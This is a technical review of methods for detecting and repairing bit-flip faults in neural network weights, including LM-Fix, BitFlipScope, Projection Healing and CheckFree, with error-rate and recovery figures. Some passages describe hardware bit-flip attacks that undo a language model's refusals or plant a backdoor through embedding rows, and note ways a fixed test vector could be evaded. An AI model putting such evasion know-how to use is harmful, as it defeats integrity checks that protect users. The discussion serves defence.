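In *Highly Robust Error Correction by Convex Programming*, Candès and Randall (2006) studied how to recover data when a few values have large errors and every value has a small one. In one test, they flipped the signs of 10% of 512 values and added so much noise that only about the first three binary digits of each value were reliable. Their method recovered the original data approximately, with a median error less than 1.4 times what the noise alone would have caused.

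For 8-bit weights, rounding changes each value by up to half a step. In a sum of 256 weights, these changes typically add up to about five steps. A flip in the top bit, worth 128 steps, would stand out, but a flip worth four steps would be indistinguishable from rounding error. If a program used this single sum to correct the top-bit flip, the repaired weight could be about five steps off. Several hundred equations would reduce this error to roughly one step, which is accurate enough for most purposes, but the repaired weights would still fail a hash check.

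Floating-point weights have much smaller rounding errors but can contain much larger faults. If a flip turns one weight into 10³⁶, adding 0.01 to it in float32 leaves it unchanged, so the sum no longer reflects the other weights. The theory of Candès and Tao allows errors of any size because it assumes exact arithmetic. A practical program would first have to remove such extreme values and then solve for them as missing weights. Li and colleagues' experiments did not include errors anywhere near that large.

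## LM-Fix and BitFlipScope: finding and repairing faults in language models

The largest network in the MILR tests had 2.4 million weights. A language model has billions, so every step of a repair takes more time or memory. Eight billion weights in bfloat16 take up 16 GB, and even a hash check has to read all of it. A phone or a small robot may have no room for a second copy, and downloading the model again over a 100-megabit connection takes about 21 minutes.

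Two methods from late 2025 reduce the work of repair by first narrowing down where the fault is. LM-Fix stores a few per cent of extra data and restores the original bits. BitFlipScope can work with or without a complete clean copy of the model for reference, but without one it can only make the damaged model useful again.

LM-Fix and BitFlipScope both use the structure of language models. A typical model is a stack of around 30 similar blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part made mostly of linear layers. Each block adds its output to a signal that runs through the whole stack, so a wrong weight in one block affects the input of every later block.

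### How LM-Fix detects a fault

*LM-Fix*, by Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, detects damage with a test vector, here a fixed text of about 200 tokens. While the weights are intact, it runs the model on this text for one step and stores the final tensor, the array of numbers from which the model would choose its next token. Later it runs the same text again and starts a repair if the new tensor differs at all from the stored one. It normally makes this check after the model has written an answer but before the user receives it.

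A longer test text detects more bit flips. Each token produces different activations, and a flip that has no visible effect with one activation may have one with another. With Llama 3.2 3B in an 8-bit floating-point format, a one-token test detected 8% of single flips and a 200-token test detected 97.1%.

Tahmasivand and colleagues injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten models. The table lists the slowdown from running a check after every answer.

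| Model | Weight format | Detected, 200 tokens | Slowdown, 200 tokens | Detected, 1,000 tokens | Slowdown, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | float32 | 96.6% | 7.7% | 98.9% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | float16 | 95.1% | 2.3% | 98.8% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8-bit float | 97.1% | 2.2% | 99.2% | 8.9% |
| Phi 4 mini | 8-bit integer | 99.8% | 1.4% | 99.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 2 7B | bfloat16 | 91.4% | 3.4% | 96.8% | 12.5% |
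| Mistral 7B | float32 | 93.7% | 4.7% | 98.0% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | bfloat16 | 93.6% | 4.0% | 98.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | float16 | 93.3% | 2.4% | 98.7% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | float16 | 91.1% | 1.0% | 97.7% | 3.5% |
| QwQ 30B | 8-bit float | 95.7% | 2.8% | 97.5% | 9.2% |

The paper's abstract claims detection of more than 94% of single flips. The average at 200 tokens is 94.7%, but five of the ten models fall below 94%. Several flips at once are easier to detect. If each flip independently had a 94.7% chance of detection, two flips would both be missed about once in 350 cases, which is consistent with the reported rate of nearly 100%.

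Phi has the best result, probably because its weights are integers. Flipping the lowest bit of an 8-bit integer changes it by a whole step, while flipping the last bit of a bfloat16 weight changes it by less than 1%, and later rounding can erase a difference that small. Most of the undetected flips were in such low-order bits.

The check takes about the same time however long the answer is, so it would slow a 20-token answer by a much larger percentage than the answers in these tests, which ran up to 200 tokens. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest checking every few minutes instead, arguing that Rowhammer attacks are slow. They cite GPUHammer, which took about 30 hours per memory bank to produce one useful flip. GPUThor has since produced thousands of flips per bank, so operators can no longer count on having that much time.

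The paper also claims that LM-Fix can handle arithmetic errors, but this can be true only of faults that last. If a processor makes a single wrong calculation while generating the user's answer, the error is gone by the time the test runs, so the test does not detect it.

### How LM-Fix restores the original bits

When the check fails, the program goes through four steps:

1. It clears the processor's cache, a small fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, and repeats the test. If the test now passes, the fault was only in the cache.
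2. It runs the test text again and compares each layer's output with a stored one to find the damaged layers.
3. Within a damaged layer, it finds the rows and columns of the weight table that contain wrong weights.
4. It solves for the weights where those rows and columns cross.

In the weight table, each row belongs to one input and each column to one output. A wrong weight in row 2, column 3 changes only the third output, which identifies the column. The program then rotates the table by 90 degrees, so that rows become columns, and finds row 2 in the same way. If the weights in row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 3 are both wrong, the suspect rows and columns cross in four places. The program has to treat all four weights as unknown, although two are correct.

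LM-Fix uses the same algebra as MILR, which needs one equation for each unknown weight. It stores the layer's outputs for 50 test inputs, which gives 50 equations per column, so it can solve for every suspect weight if they lie in no more than 50 rows. Fifty wrong weights can never lie in more than 50 rows, which explains the stated limit of 50 parameters per layer. Damage to a whole block of memory would probably be harder to repair than scattered flips, because PyTorch, the software used in the tests, stores the weights for one output side by side. A fault that destroyed 100 neighbouring weights could leave a single column with 100 unknowns and only 50 equations.

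MILR's stored data could take as much room as a copy of the weights because MILR had to solve for whole layers. LM-Fix needs far less because it first narrows the search. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, each column has 4,096 weights but only 50 stored outputs, or 1.2% as many numbers. The outputs are larger numbers than the weights, so each needs more bits. The reported total for recovery is 1.9% to 5% of the model's size, or roughly 300 to 800 MB for a 16 GB model. This data must stay undamaged, but it is too large for the protected on-chip memory that RADAR uses.

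LM-Fix reads each weight's bits as an integer to avoid the rounding errors that made MILR's repairs inexact. In bfloat16, 0.01 is stored as 0011110000100100, or 15,396 as an integer. Suppose a test input multiplies this weight by 3 and the other weights in the column contribute 20,000, so the stored output is 66,188. If the weight is later lost, the program subtracts 20,000 from the stored output and divides by 3 to get 15,396 again. The integer is a poor guide to the weight's size, but it identifies every bit, and integer sums aren't rounded if the computer allows enough digits. The restored weight should therefore pass a hash check.

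### What the speed and attack results rest on

Tahmasivand and colleagues report that recovery was more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model. They compared it with loading from a local disk and from a remote server, but give the headline figure without specifying which. At 5 GB per second, a disk would reload 16 GB in 3.2 seconds, so a repair 100 times faster would take 32 milliseconds. The A100 processor used in the tests needs about 8 milliseconds to read 16 GB from its own memory, so several passes through the model would use most of that time. A repair could take more than 12 seconds and still be 100 times faster than the 21-minute download.

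An operator with a local copy and block hashes could replace only the damaged blocks instead of reloading the whole model. LM-Fix is therefore most useful on devices that keep no local copy and have a poor network connection.

Besides random flips, Tahmasivand and colleagues tested LM-Fix against two attacks that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Neither attack was designed to evade LM-Fix. They used one model, Llama 3.2 3B in 8-bit floating point, with 5 to 25 flips, and report that LM-Fix detected and repaired every case.

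### BitFlipScope with a clean model

In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) consider two situations, one where the operator has an undamaged copy of the model and one where only the damaged model is available. With a clean copy, they run both models on the same text and compare the signals after each block using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are positive multiples of each other and lower otherwise.

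The two signals match until the damaged block, where their similarity drops. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, the similarity fell to 0.81 at block 12. Within that block, one of the feed-forward layers had the lowest similarity, 0.38. The program then hashes the weight tables in that layer and compares the mismatched table with the clean one, weight by weight, until it finds the flipped bit.

Karamat and colleagues tested four blocks in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, flipping one bit at a time in the attention and feed-forward layers. They located the fault in every case, and copying back the clean weights restored full accuracy.

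They calculate that a 16-block model would need about 17 million comparisons of individual weights instead of 1.9 billion. These figures overstate the advantage, because running the damaged model reads all its weights anyway. An operator could instead hash each of the example model's 112 weight tables and compare the results with stored hashes, which would identify the damaged table without running either model. The stored hashes would take up less than 4 KB.

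### BitFlipScope without a clean model

The more original part of BitFlipScope deals with a damaged model on its own. If h is the signal entering a block and F(h) is what the block adds to it, the signal leaving the block is h + F(h). Karamat and colleagues multiply the block's contribution by a factor α:

h + αF(h)

They try eight values of α, from 0.6 to 1.4, and for each one measure the model's loss, meaning its error on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Small changes to a healthy block should make little difference. Strengthening a damaged block makes the loss much worse, while weakening it reduces the loss.

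For each block, they add up the sizes of the eight changes in loss, ignoring their signs. The total is the block's sensitivity score. They then look for a score far above the others, using the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median:

z = (score − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Suppose five blocks have scores of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 9.0. The median is 1.1 and the MAD is 0.1, so the last block has a z of about 53. An ordinary z-score, which BARE-AI uses for weights, would be only 2.0, because the outlier raises the mean and standard deviation.

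Karamat and colleagues flag a block if z is above 6. They repair the model by setting α to 0 for that block, so the signal passes through it unchanged. They then repeat the search until they flag no more blocks, so they can find a second fault that the first had hidden.

In both Llama models, the damaged block had the highest score in all four tests. In two further tests with two damaged blocks in the smaller model, the search found both. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, the source of the test questions, before and after a single bit flip.

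| Model | Before damage | After one flip | After switching off the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

Karamat and colleagues describe this as recovering 82.7% and 80.0% of the lost performance. But they measure from the damaged models' scores, which are far below the 25% that guessing would give. If recovery is measured from 25% instead, the figures are 72% and 70%. The repair switched off roughly 100 million weights in the smaller model to remove one wrong bit. It works as well as it does because neighbouring blocks have partly similar functions.

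The method needs only some questions with correct answers, not reference weights or outputs. It ranked the damaged block first with as few as 64 questions. A full search of a 32-block model runs the whole question set 256 times, but testing two values of α per block seemed to be enough, which would reduce this to 64 runs.

The evidence on false alarms is thin. Karamat and colleagues report that a healthy model never triggered one, but they give the number of runs only as "N". They also chose bit flips that do great harm, so the tests measure how well the method finds obvious faults. A backdoor that leaves the answers to ordinary questions unchanged would also leave the loss unchanged, and no block would stand out. Attacks that make a model answer harmful requests could go unnoticed for the same reason. MMLU also doesn't measure whether a model with one block missing still refuses such requests.

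### Three criticisms of LM-Fix

Karamat and colleagues criticise LM-Fix for relying on one fixed test vector, missing flips with little effect, and needing extra memory.

The most serious objection is that a fixed test vector leaves some weights untested. A language model looks up each input token in an embedding table, which has one row of weights per token in the vocabulary. A test of 200 tokens reads at most 200 rows, so a bit flip in any other row cannot affect the result unless the model also uses the table at its output.

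Llama 3.1 8B has separate input and output tables. The input table has about 128,000 rows and contains about 6.5% of the model's weights. Even an input of 1,000 tokens would use less than 1% of the rows, so flips in the rest would go undetected. If Tahmasivand and colleagues had spread their flips evenly over all the weights, they could have detected at most about 93.5% of them. They report 98.1%, so their tests must have largely left out this table. An attacker could still target it. Liu and Chen cite an attack called TrojBits that flips bits in word embeddings, and a flip in the row of a rare token could serve as a backdoor.

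More test vectors would help and would need little storage, since the reference for each takes less than 1 KB. Covering all 128,000 tokens would take at least 640 vectors of 200 tokens each, though hashing the embedding table would be easier. Choosing the test vector at random from a secret set would also make it harder for an attacker to find bit flips that the test misses.

Tahmasivand and colleagues found no meaningful change in perplexity in models with flips that LM-Fix had missed, which partly answers the objection about missed flips. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that overall measures such as accuracy can make models look resilient to random flips when their generated text shows otherwise. That study did not look specifically at the low-order flips that LM-Fix misses, so it is only a reason for caution. When damage is accidental, most of these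 flips are probably harmless. But because LM-Fix can miss them, passing its test doesn't prove that the weights are intact, whereas a matching hash practically does.

BitFlipScope's objection to LM-Fix's memory use is weak, given its own repair methods. Its exact repair needs a complete clean copy of the model, which is at least 20 times as much data as LM-Fix stores. Its other repair needs almost no extra data, but the model loses 10 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

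Unlike hashing, the LM-Fix test runs the model's calculations, so it can also detect a processor that keeps multiplying correct weights wrongly. Solving for the weights would not repair that fault, but LM-Fix alerts an administrator if the problem persists.

### Exact comparison and rounding

LM-Fix treats any difference from the stored tensor as damage, so a healthy model must always produce exactly the same tensor. Floating-point arithmetic does not guarantee this, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258.

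GPU software chooses the order in which it adds numbers partly according to the chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using Nvidia's standard library at 32-bit precision. None of the seven gave identical bits on all three chips. Where two chips disagreed, at least 88% of the output values differed, although by no more than about five parts in a million of the output's scale. A healthy model on an H100 would therefore fail the test if the reference tensor came from an A100.

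*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) suggests that splitting a model across more GPUs may also increase the variation. An operator can handle these differences by computing a new reference on each machine, right after loading a verified model.

Changing batch sizes are a greater problem for a busy service, which processes several users' requests together. The size of this batch also affects the order of the additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls this the largest source of variation. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a calculation can be perfectly repeatable within one batch and still give different results in another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that even when the text stays the same, the probabilities behind it can vary, and LM-Fix compares numbers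 at that level.

To save time, Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest running the test in the same batch as users' requests. On an ordinary server, this could cause frequent false alarms. Running the test by itself, with the same software and batch size every time, should avoid them, because a single GPU normally repeats an identical calculation exactly. LM-Fix's experiments used one A100, so they don't show whether exact comparison works across different GPUs.

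Cooper and colleagues wrote matrix-multiplication programs that always add in the same order. With these programs, linear layers gave the same bits on all three chips and at every tested batch size up to 64. The programs do not cover attention or normalisation, so the final tensor could still differ. A server could use such programs only for the test vector, which would leave ordinary requests at full speed. After a false alarm, LM-Fix's integer equations could also confirm that the weights in the suspect layers are intact, because integer sums are the same in any order.

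BitFlipScope first compares clean models with each other to measure the differences caused by rounding. It then sets its threshold so that only one in 1,000 of these differences exceeds it. With 30 blocks to compare, up to 3% of checks on a healthy model could still flag a block. It also misses real damage smaller than the usual variation.

### Rotating the weights to prevent a collapse

Rotated Robustness, Liu and Chen's method from the opening section, rotates activations and weights to prevent collapses, but it does not repair damage. It protects only the weights of linear layers, so embeddings, normalisation weights and quantisation scale factors need other safeguards.

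Under the 2019 search attack, unprotected models exceeded a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 bit flips. With the rotation, six of the eight models stayed below that level through all 100 flips, and the other two exceeded it after 79 and 99. The rotation increased the time to generate each token by 0.5% to 9.8%.

The same experiments show that RADAR's approach works poorly on heavily damaged language models, where its repairs did far more harm than the bit flips. Liu and Chen flipped about three in every 10,000 bits at random in four models. With RADAR, perplexity exceeded 100 in all 1,000 trials on each model, while the unprotected versions failed in at most 3.4% of trials. At that flip rate, about one in seven groups of 512 weights has a flip in a top bit, and RADAR sets most of those groups to zero.

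Rotation could make BitFlipScope less effective when it searches without a clean model, because a flip that barely affects the loss is harder to locate. LM-Fix's exact comparison depends less on how much harm a flip does. An operator could therefore use rotation to keep a damaged model working until LM-Fix restores the original bits, although nobody has reported testing the two together.

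## Projection Healing: repairing weights under radiation without a spare copy

LM-Fix can restore lost weights only while its stored test outputs are intact. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) describes Projection Healing, which stores no such data. Training pushes the weights towards regular patterns that a program can recompute from a formula at any time. A weight that doesn't fit the patterns is probably damaged, and the other weights show roughly what its value should be. Ma and Bloom designed the method for satellites, particle accelerators and other places where radiation keeps damaging memory and the hardware often has no error correction.

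### AI chips in orbit

Radiation-resistant chips exist, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for affordable AI computing in orbit because they are expensive, slow and several generations behind. Companies are launching ordinary AI chips instead. According to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*, the start-up Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 in November 2025, and Google launched four of its tensor processing units (TPUs) on 1 October 2026.

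Google had already tested one of its TPUs, the Trillium, in a proton beam. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad (the rad is a unit of radiation dose), and the accumulated dose caused no permanent failure up to 15,000 rad. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) estimate that a well-shielded chip in low orbit would absorb about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad in five years.

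Errors from single particles are a more immediate problem. The test produced about one silent data corruption per 17 rad and one uncorrectable memory error per 44 rad. In orbit, each chip would have nearly nine silent data corruptions and about 3.4 uncorrectable memory errors a year. That memory error rate is about 35 times the rate for the H100s in the Delta supercomputer on the ground, although the chips and their memories differ.

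Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the silent errors are probably acceptable for inference. They estimate about one error per three million inferences, at one inference per second. The estimate holds only if each error spoils a single answer, but a wrong weight affects every answer until something rewrites it. Their test stopped at the first significant error, so it could not show how long the effects would last.

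Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, let their test continue after an error. They ran ResNet-20 in a proton beam on a small commodity board whose main memory has no ECC. The network classified a set of ten images in blocks of 100 classifications. In one block, the first 61 classifications were correct and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although none of the images showed a bird. The board kept running at normal speed, and the system log, the power readings and a test of 0.5% of the memory showed nothing unusual.

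The wrong answers continued until the program reloaded the model and the chip's configuration, which it did after every block. Without the reload, they could have lasted much longer. Memon and colleagues could not tell which component had failed, so damaged weights are only one possible cause.

Other tests provide less information about bit flips. *Space AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small GPU board, kept working after moderate radiation doses but with reduced performance. In *NASA Testing Confirms EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Radiation Resilience* (Cox, 2026), EdgeCortix reports that its chip did very well in NASA's heavy-ion tests, but the announcement gives no error rates. There are no error rates from Google's satellite yet either. It returned its first AI response in late October (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype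 satellite*), and The Ritz Herald's *Google Satellite Returns First AI Response From Orbit* lists radiation tests among the next steps.

### Strikes that flip several bits

A high-energy particle leaves a trail of electric charge in a chip. Where memory cells are small and close together, the charge can flip several neighbouring bits at once. In Ma and Bloom's simulations, about a third of strikes flip more than one bit, and the largest flip 256. They took that fraction from earlier work on memory chips, where the share was 29.1% for one generation and 38.5% for the next, smaller one.

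Most simulated strikes flip a single bit, but those that flip more than one account for about three-quarters of all flipped bits. This is a problem for SECDED, which can correct only one wrong bit in each word of memory.

### Training weights to follow patterns

Projection Healing works on one row of weights at a time, where a row contains all the weights that one neuron applies to its inputs. It uses a set of patterns, which are cosine waves of the kind JPEG uses to compress pictures. The first pattern is constant, the second changes gradually from one end of the row to the other, and later ones rise and fall more often. Ma and Bloom use the first 32. Adding these in different amounts can produce many smooth rows of 200 weights, each described by 32 numbers.

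Nothing in ordinary training makes rows smooth, so Ma and Bloom add a penalty. The penalty applies when, on average, more than 5% of a row's energy (the sum of its squared weights) lies outside the 32 patterns. A similar penalty applies to each hidden layer's outputs before the non-linear step. The network can adapt to these penalties because the order of neurons within a hidden layer is arbitrary.

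The patterns don't have to be smooth, since a random set worked about as well on five of the six tasks that Ma and Bloom tried. Ma and Bloom prefer cosines because a short formula reproduces them exactly, so the program doesn't have to keep them in memory, where radiation could damage them.

They also use fault-aware training, an established technique that exposes a network to simulated damage while it learns. On some passes, the training program sets a quarter of each layer's input connections to zero, and on others it reverses the signs of 15%. The affected connections are always next to each other, like the bits in a burst. The program then penalises the network for any change in its prediction. This makes the network more tolerant of damage but doesn't repair it.

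### How the repair works

Let t be a row as it stands in memory. The program first calculates r, the closest row to t that the patterns can produce. This is called a projection and is written r = tBBᵀ, where each column of B holds one pattern. The program then gives each weight a mismatch score:

s_i = (t_i − r_i)² / (max |t|)²

Dividing by the square of the row's largest weight makes scores comparable between rows. If the highest score is above 0.18 and more than twice the row's average score, the program treats the row as damaged. It gives each weight in that row a factor α_i, which is close to 1 for scores well above 0.35 and close to 0 for scores well below. Next it multiplies each weight by 1 − α_i, which practically removes the suspect ones, and projects the result onto the patterns again to get q. The healed row is

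t′_i = (1 − α_i) t_i + α_i q_i

so healthy weights keep their values and suspect ones take theirs from the second projection.

Suppose a row consists of four 8-bit weights, all equal to 4, and the only pattern is the constant one. Projecting a row then means replacing every weight with the row's average. If the top bit of the last weight flips, it becomes −124:

| Step | First three weights | Last weight |
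|---|---|---|
| Row in memory | 4 | −124 |
| First projection, r | −28 | −28 |
| Mismatch score, s | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Factor, α | about 0 | about 1 |
| Row without the suspect weight | 4 | 0 |
| Second projection, q | 3 | 3 |
| Healed row, t′ | 4 | 3 |

The repair needs two projections because the wrong weight affects the first one too. Here the −124 pulls the average down to −28, far from the true value of 4. The first projection still helps find the weight that fits worst, and the second can then leave that weight out.

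The healed weight is 3 instead of 4 because the second projection counts the missing weight as zero. Dividing the sum of 12 by three rather than four would have given 4. The repair is functional but inexact. In a row of 200 weights that fits the 32 patterns perfectly, a single repaired weight would average about 84% of its true value.

Ma and Bloom also tried a simpler repair, replacing outlying weights with the median of their row, much as BARE-AI replaces them with a layer's average. With this repair, the total error over all levels of damage was 7% to 87% higher than with the projections.

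The weight check mainly catches flips in the top bit. In one set of trained networks, such a flip raised the share of flagged rows by 77 percentage points, while a flip in the second-highest bit raised it by only four. Flips in the second-highest bit cause almost a third of the damage from single flips. The check also flagged 9% of undamaged rows. A lower threshold would catch more flips but cause more false alarms, and it made the overall result worse in Ma and Bloom's tests.

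The program applies the same procedure to each hidden layer's outputs to catch some of what the weight check misses. The first layer relies entirely on this output check. Its rows have only 5 to 21 weights, so the patterns can reproduce almost any row and no weight stands out.

### Six prediction tasks

Ma and Bloom tested networks that predict a number, such as the price of a house, the redshift of a galaxy, the remaining life of a jet engine or the heat at which boiling becomes dangerous in a reactor. The networks had between 18,000 and 70,000 weights of 8 bits each. For each level of damage, they simulated 400 random sets of strikes on each of eight trained versions.

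Their main measure is excess error, which is how much higher a damaged network's error is than the best undamaged network's, summed over damage levels from light to very heavy. With the same trained weights, switching on run-time repair reduced excess error by 23.4% on average, ranging from 15.9% on the house-price task to 33.7% on the jet-engine task.

This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the patterned networks did worse than ordinary fault-aware ones when the repair was off. Compared with fault-aware training alone, the complete method reduced excess error by 13.7% on average, and not at all on the galaxy task. This smaller figure is the relevant one for a designer choosing between the two.

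Ma and Bloom also measured how much protection lengthened what they call the scrub interval, the time a network can run before it needs a clean copy of its weights. They found what share of weight bits had to flip before a network's error rose by 5%, 10% or 50%. If flips accumulate at a steady rate, doubling that share doubles the interval. The table gives the median interval as a multiple of the interval without protection.

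| Rise in error | SECDED | Projection Healing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.62 | 2.04 |
| 10% | 1.43 | 2.06 |
| 50% | 1.07 | 1.96 |

SECDED did better with light damage. While no more than 1% of the bits had flipped, its median excess error was 49% of the unprotected network's, compared with 76% for Projection Healing. The result also depends on the share of strikes that flip several bits. If 10% did so instead of a third, Projection Healing's interval at a 5% rise in error would be a quarter shorter than SECDED's.

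The test also puts SECDED at somewhat of a disadvantage. Memory designers spread neighbouring bits over several words so that a burst puts fewer wrong bits in each. Ma and Bloom include this protection but acknowledge that their simulated bursts defeat it more often than real ones would. They also inject all the damage at once, whereas real SECDED memory can scrub itself regularly without a clean copy.

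The Projection Healing team did not test an obvious rival, Guan and colleagues' in-place zero-space ECC, which also needs no extra memory. The team expects that method to perform about as well as SECDED.

Forcing the weights into patterns makes an undamaged network slightly less accurate. The median rise in error over an ordinary network was 0.3% and the mean about 2%, but on the reactor task the rise was 11.8%. An operator who can accept a rise of at most 5% could not use the patterned network for that task.

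### When the repair is worth having

Ma and Bloom estimate that about one bit in a million flips each day in low Earth orbit. At that rate, the unprotected reactor network would become 5% less accurate in 1.7 years. The repaired network would take 6.0 years, though it starts with a higher error. Unprotected networks would take about nine years to lose that much accuracy on one of the other tasks, and 25 years or more on three. Most would therefore lose less than 5% of their accuracy during a five-year mission, even without repair.

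Ma and Bloom see no need for the method at airliner altitude. They estimate that about a tenth of the bits would flip every second inside a reactor core, and at that rate no network they tested would remain useful for more than a few seconds. The method makes most sense at radiation levels between these two, perhaps near a particle accelerator, but they give no estimate for that setting.

Even there, the operator eventually needs a clean copy, because in the experiments the healed values went into a temporary working copy. The damaged values stayed in memory, where further strikes would add to the damage until a reload. A clean copy of the largest network takes about 70 KB, and sending it over a one-megabit-per-second link would take just over half a second. For networks this small, a spare copy with a hash may well be simpler than Projection Healing, as long as the copy survives and the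 device can pause to load it.

Healing every weight before every inference would also take about 130 times as many multiplications as normal when the network processes one input at a time. Ma and Bloom suggest healing the weights once every 256 inferences and writing the results back to memory, which reduces the total to between 2 and 3.5 times the normal number. They did not test repeated write-backs under radiation, and writing back could make the changes from false alarms permanent.

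The simulations did not include damage to the scale factors that convert the stored integers into weights. A wrong scale factor multiplies a whole row by the same amount, which leaves the mismatch scores unchanged, so the weight check would not detect it. The check on the layer's outputs might detect it.

### Larger networks

The largest network in the study had 70,457 weights, so the results are weak evidence about models with millions or billions. Ma and Bloom also believe that a model cannot be adapted to the patterns after it has been trained. A developer would have to include the penalties from the start of training, so testing the method on a large language model would be expensive.

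One of their tests suggests that wider layers would need more patterns. In a smaller version of the house-price network, with rows of 48 to 64 weights, using four patterns raised the undamaged network's error from 0.53 to 0.71, while using 16 raised it only to 0.55. Sixteen is a quarter to a third of the row length. At that proportion, a language-model layer with 4,096 inputs would need more than 1,000 patterns, and the repair would still at least double the arithmetic.

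Larger networks have still worked under milder constraints. For example, Guan and colleagues limited the size of most weights, and the real-number code applied its equations to a single output layer. Projection Healing is much more restrictive. It builds each row of 200 weights from 32 patterns, which leaves the row only 16% of its normal freedom, apart from the small share of energy allowed outside those patterns.

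Large models in orbit would also probably run on chips like Google's TPU, whose main memory already has ECC. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends protecting such systems with ECC and scrubbing for memory, repeated calculation for critical results, and plausibility checks on outputs. Projection Healing could at most supplement these measures by repairing weights corrupted by errors that ECC failed to correct.

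If a large network tolerated such strict patterns, it might not need Projection Healing. The 32 numbers that describe a row of 200 weights could be stored six times in less space than the row, and a majority vote among the copies could then restore them exactly. Storing only these numbers would discard whatever part of the row lies outside the patterns, which might lower accuracy. Ma and Bloom did not compare their method with this alternative.

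## CheckFree: rebuilding lost layers from their neighbours

Projection Healing estimates a damaged weight from the other weights in its row, while CheckFree replaces whole groups of lost layers with a blend of the layers before and after them. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) presents CheckFree as a method for training language models on cheap machines that can become unavailable at any time. It needs no copy of the lost weights, but the replacements are only approximate and need further training to correct them.

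### How a training run loses layers

A large model often doesn't fit on one machine, so developers train it in a pipeline. They divide its layers into consecutive groups, called stages, and give each stage to a different machine. A model with 24 layers might have six stages of four layers each. Data passes through the stages in sequence to produce a prediction. The error then passes through them in reverse, so each machine can compute how to change its weights. If the machine with layers 9 to 12 fails, the weights of those layers are lost, but the other 20 layers survive.

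Large runs usually have several such pipelines, so a replacement can normally copy the lost stage from another replica. *MeCeFO* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids waiting for the replacement by having a neighbouring machine in the pipeline fetch the weights and do both machines' work. The neighbour skips part of the calculation of weight changes to keep up. During training of a 7-billion-parameter model, frequent failures reduced throughput by only 4.18%.

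CheckFree is meant for cases where every copy of a stage is lost. This can happen with spot machines, which are spare cloud capacity that providers rent out but can take back at short notice. Thorpe, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Bamboo*, put their price at about 30% of the normal rate. In a one-day record from Amazon's cloud, they counted 127 times when machines were withdrawn, and in 120 of these all the withdrawn machines were in the same zone. A developer who keeps all copies of a stage close together to save on communication could therefore lose them all at once.

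### Two ways to keep the exact weights

The usual answer is to reload a checkpoint and repeat the lost work. When Thorpe and colleagues did this while training GPT-2 on 64 spot machines, restarts and repeated work took up 77% of the time. Saving a large model is also slow. According to Blagoev and colleagues, a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model is about 700 GB, because it includes the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight. Saving it over a connection of 500 megabits per second would take about three hours. They estimate more than 20 minutes for that connection, which fits 500 megabytes per second instead.

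Bamboo instead makes each machine hold the next machine's layers as well as its own. Each machine also runs the training data forward through these extra layers, mostly while it would otherwise be waiting for other stages. It runs the backward calculation for them only if the next machine fails. Training can then continue with the exact weights. In the GPT-2 test, the share of time spent on useful training rose from 23% to 84%.

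Bamboo needs about 1.5 times as many machines to make room for the extra layers, and it made each training step of the language model BERT about 20% longer. It also fails if two neighbouring machines disappear at the same time, so Thorpe and colleagues place neighbours in different zones.

### Blending the neighbouring stages

CheckFree gives a new machine a weighted average of the stages on either side of the lost one:

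W_i = (ω_{i−1} W_{i−1} + ω_{i+1} W_{i+1}) / (ω_{i−1} + ω_{i+1})

Here W_i is the weights of stage i, and ω is the squared size of a stage's most recent gradient. The formula gives more influence to a stage with a large gradient because that stage is still changing quickly. The new stage is meant to take over some of the work that this neighbour has not yet learned to do well.

Suppose two weights in the same position in the neighbouring stages are 0.02 and 0.06, with ω values of 1 and 3. The new weight is (1 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.06) / 4 = 0.05. The lost weight may have been −0.01, but there is no way to tell from the calculation. CheckFree then raises the new stage's learning rate by 10%. This makes each training step move the weights further, which helps the stage move away from its rough starting values.

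CheckFree rebuilds each lost layer from a weighted average of the layers one stage before and one stage after it. With four layers per stage, it rebuilds layer 9 from layers 5 and 13, not 8 and 10. In an early test on a 500-million-parameter model, the model learned faster with this weighted average than with a plain average of the two stages. Copying the previous stage did worse than either average, and starting from random numbers did worst.

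### Why a neighbour can stand in for a lost layer

Neighbouring layers can partly replace each other because each layer only adds to a signal that bypasses it through a skip connection. If the signal is 10 and a layer adds 0.5, a substitute that adds 0.4 gives 10.4 instead of 10.5, so the next layer receives nearly the same input. Without the skip connection, the layer's output would be the whole signal, and a poor substitute would disrupt every layer after it.

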